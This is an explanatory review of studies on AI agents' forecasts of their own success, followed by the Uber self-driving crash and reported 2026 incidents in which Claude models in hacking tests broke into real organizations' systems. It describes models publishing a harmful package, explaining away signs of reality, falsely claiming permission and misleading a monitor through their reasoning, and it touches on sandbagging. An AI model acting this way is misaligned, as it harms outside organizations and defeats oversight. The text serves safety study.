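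Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable Llama and GPT models did not tend to make better forecasts. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as capability rose, and AUROC tended to improve. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

### A game of paid contracts

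In a second experiment, a model chose whether to accept each of nine programming contracts, offered one at a time. An accepted contract earned $1 if the code passed every test and cost $1 if it failed. Declining was free. On average, half the contracts were solvable, so a model that accepted everything would average $0, while one that accepted only the solvable contracts would average $4.50. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from them. The 512 versions of the game covered every possible sequence of solvable and unsolvable contracts.

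GPT-4.1 barely changed its behavior, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. Other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned more with experience, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. Their ability to tell solvable contracts from unsolvable ones hardly improved, but being selective can raise profits even when that ability is weak. For example, a model that accepts half the contracts and can solve 60% of those earns an average of 10 cents per offer. All the models remained overconfident, with average forecasts of success above 50% when they could solve only half the tasks.

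The models' decisions were largely consistent with their own forecasts. At each level of profit, a single cutoff in the stated probability predicted nearly all of a model's choices. The cutoff that maximizes average profit is 50% if the forecasts are accurate. The models demanded more than that, which economists call risk aversion. Barkan and colleagues described it with a utility function u(w), the value to the model of having made w dollars. At the cutoff p, accepting and declining are equally good:

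p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

If u(0) = 0, u(1) = 1 and the cutoff is 80%, then u(−1) = −4, so losing a dollar counts four times as much as gaining one. The researchers also checked that utility increases with wealth, as it should for a rational decision-maker. But any cutoff between 0 and 100% produces an increasing function, so that check could not fail. The evidence for rationality is that the models kept to a cutoff.

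The poor results therefore came mostly from the forecasts. Risk aversion partly made up for the forecasting errors, because a contract with a stated 80% chance of success might really have a 50% chance. Risk aversion also explains why a small fall in confidence could greatly reduce the number of accepted contracts. If many forecasts are just above the 80% cutoff, lowering them by a few points puts many of them below it.

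The game does not show that a model can identify its own particular strengths. The researchers drew the contracts from tasks that the original models had either all solved or all failed, so a general ability to judge difficulty, like the one Moran and Whiting found, would be enough to make a profit.

Better self-knowledge could also make a misused agent more dangerous. Barkan and colleagues point out that failed actions can expose an agent carrying out a cyberattack, so an agent that could predict its failures would be harder to catch. A model hiding its abilities by aiming for a particular low score would also need accurate forecasts. If it were overconfident, it would fail too many questions and score suspiciously low.

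### Estimates while the work is under way

An agent might judge its chances of success better after seeing more of a task. Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes a bug in an existing software project. Ten models could take up to 70 actions per task and gave a new estimate of their chances after each action.

The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, which at first helped distinguish these from tasks they would fail, but it then slowly rose on the failed tasks too. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this test, became substantially less overconfident. Four of the ten models distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better after finishing than after the first action. The models that could reason before answering did no better than the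 others.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied harder repairs, which changed 107 lines across four files on average. For each of 100 tasks, one agent worked on the repair and a second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success at several stages. Before the work began, the second agent could read the project's files but not run anything. It later reviewed the unfinished work and then the completed repair.

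The agents became less confident as they worked. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters, while its actual success rate was 27%. Its confidence fell in 97% of runs, and fell slightly more in those that succeeded (46 points) than in those that failed (38 points). The AUROC of its estimates dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. A developer who stopped the agent when its doubt grew would have been about as likely to stop a successful run as a failing one. Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

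The opposite trends for Claude models may come from differences in study design. Agents in the earlier study rated their own progress, while those in the later one reviewed another agent's work. The models and tasks also differed.

### Asking the agent to look for bugs

The table shows the average predicted success rate in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, followed by the AUROC. In the last column, the reviewing agent was told to search the finished repair for bugs before giving its estimate.

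| Model | Tasks solved | Before starting | After finishing | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% / 0.62 | 73% / 0.58 | 61% / 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% / 0.53 | 77% / 0.51 | 62% / 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% / 0.64 | 61% / 0.55 | 47% / 0.64 |

The agents were, if anything, slightly worse at telling successes from failures after seeing the finished repair than before starting work. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. One failed repair added a missing item to a list, and the reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The agent looking for bugs found that a later step would still drop the item, and gave the repair a 25% chance.

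Searching for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models, but not always by revealing faults. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points on successful repairs and 12 on failed ones, so the search made it more cautious without helping it tell the two apart. Claude's estimates fell by 8 and 16 points, and Gemini's by 5 and 18, which suggests that these two agents found some real faults. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, none of these differences was statistically significant.

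The study gives another example of misleading agreement. Before the work began, the three models made the same forecast of success or failure for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared forecasts were right. When the agents looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those. Part of that improvement would come from pessimism alone, because most of the repairs failed.

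### Whether a known weakness changes the decision

An agent may have accurate information about its weaknesses and still not use it. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) measured how accurately 16 models answered questions in eight subject areas. An area counted as weak for a model if its accuracy there was below its own median. The models then worked on tasks that combined two areas, and could do each part themselves, use a tool or hand it over. The confident failure rate is the share of weak-area parts that a model did alone and got wrong.

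| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information about past results | 60.0% |
| The model sees its own scores | 60.5% |
| It also has instructions to act on them | 51.4% |
| An outside program uses the scores to decide what to hand over | 14.3% |

Showing the model the scores made no difference, and adding instructions helped only somewhat. The large drop in the last row is partly a result of the design, because a program that hands over work in weak areas gives the model fewer chances to fail there. The overall success rate is a fairer measure, and it rose from 37% to 48% with a helper that was right only half the time. About 39% of the handovers were unnecessary.

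These results seem to conflict with the contract game, where the models' choices closely followed their forecasts. This may be because a model in the game had to state a probability for the particular task in the same reply as its decision. The scores in Wang's study described whole subject areas, so a model had to work out what they implied for the task at hand. The two studies also tested different models, and Wang's were mostly open-weight. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only leading proprietary model in Wang's study, so the result may not apply to stronger agents. Newer models have since replaced nearly all those in the three studies.

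### Three failures in an unfamiliar situation

Programming tests show clearly whether an agent succeeded. Outside such tests, an agent may also be wrong about its surroundings, and this can happen in three ways:

- It does not register that anything important is unusual.
- It registers the evidence but explains it away.
- It accepts that the situation is different and goes on anyway.

A better novelty detector might keep an agent from overlooking a change, but it would do little if the agent dismisses the warning or does not treat the change as a reason to stop.

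### A pedestrian outside a crosswalk

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the software's outputs in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

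| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
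| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors had detected Herzberg in time for the car to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 meters away from where it hit her, traveling at about 45 miles per hour. It could have stopped in roughly 42 meters without exceeding the software's braking limits.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the software's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it kept classifying someone as a pedestrian and used the person's observed speed. But each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's past positions, and with them the evidence that something was moving steadily across the road.

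There were two possible signs that the software could not identify the object. The first was the label "other", which meant an unknown object, like the extra class that some image classifiers have for unfamiliar inputs. But the software treated unknown objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. The second was that the classification changed repeatedly, but the software had no rule for slowing down when this happened. It reported no faults during the trip.

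Uber had limited the software to roads it had mapped in advance, and its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Because this limit defined the software's domain of competence by location, it did not protect against unfamiliar events on those roads.

When the software finally predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might cause dangerous sudden stops. The software then sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard when a crash was already unavoidable.

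The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video on her phone. The NTSB also blamed Uber's weak safety procedures. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be off when its own software was driving. In simulations by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

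Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. The company told investigators that the revised version would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune. The change fixes a weakness that the crash exposed, but it doesn't show how the software would handle another event its designers had not considered.

### Security tests that reached real systems

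In 2026, several Claude models misjudged their surroundings during tests of their hacking ability. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional organization's computers and was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. On July 30, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic reported three incidents in which models had broken into real organizations' systems. In September, it described a fourth and analyzed the first three in detail. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which testers at the UK AI Security Institute had given a model internet access on purpose.

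An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 rarely considered that it might have left the exercise. Only 1% of the passages in its written reasoning mentioned that a target might belong to an unrelated organization, and none addressed whether the model had permission to attack. The model had also tried to end the task after accidentally making its intended target unreachable, but the command didn't work. It tried to end the task seven more times during the run.

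During one run, Claude Mythos 5 saw strong evidence that it was on the real internet but usually described it as part of a very elaborate simulation. It published a harmful software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later showed individual observations from the run to fresh copies of the same model, which classified 79% of the observations as signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model clearly drew that conclusion after only 1 in 100 of its actions.

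The models reasonably trusted their instructions at first, since a security test is normally a closed exercise. But no observation could rule out a perfect copy of the internet, so the only argument against one is that it is implausible from the start. A fourth model, which Anthropic used only for research, concluded that it was inside such a copy. It stopped when it recognized a real company's name, but when researchers replayed that moment, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays.

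Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but continued, assuming that the company had agreed to take part. The company's name closely resembled that of the fictional organization. In response to follow-up questions, the model identified the company as real 89% of the time and claimed to have permission 75% of the time. When the researchers asked who had given that permission, the model always admitted that it had no permission.

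### What stopped the models

To find out what the models' decisions depended on, Anthropic replayed key moments with altered information.

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the systems were real | No clear change in its actions |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the live internet | Dropped its original plan every time, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays |
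| Opus 4.7 | Stronger signs that the company was real | Engaged with the target in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target that access was not permitted | 23%, mostly only reading information |
| Opus 4.7 | An explicit prohibition from the operator | 0% |

At one decision point, Mythos 5 acknowledged that the target might be real in about 11% of replays. The stronger evidence raised that share to 88% but did not make the model any more cautious. It is therefore hard to tell whether the model had explained the evidence away or noticed it and continued anyway. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text found some signs of unstated doubt, but they can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats their results as weak evidence.

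Because of this difficulty, the company corrected its first account of the incidents. In July it had attributed them mainly to operational errors, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have drawn such firm conclusions about the models' beliefs from their statements alone.

The models' earlier actions also affected how they responded to warnings. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came right before the decision, but in only 40% when three steps came in between. The research model's behavior changed when it was told that it could end a broken task without penalty. It then always ended the task within four steps of losing its target. This supports the idea behind formal models of asking for help, in which an agent always has a safe alternative to acting.

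Biased reasoning can also mislead a second model that checks the first. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, in which Mythos 5 insisted that everything was simulated. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Other monitors that the company had built to block attempts to leave a test environment reliably caught the behavior.

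### Newer models in simulated tests

Anthropic built a simulated version of the security exercise to compare models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. But the released version of Opus 4.6, an older model, had a rate of 21%, so Mythos 5 may have been unusually bad, and the figures don't show steady progress from one generation to the next.

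In every run where Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful, it had first stated that the environment was fake, and this time the statement was true. Testers therefore cannot tell from these runs whether the model correctly recognized a simulation or convinced itself of one as an excuse. A more realistic simulation would help, but testers cannot safely let the models attack real systems to settle the question. METR, an independent evaluation group, has agreed to investigate the original incidents with access to the full records.
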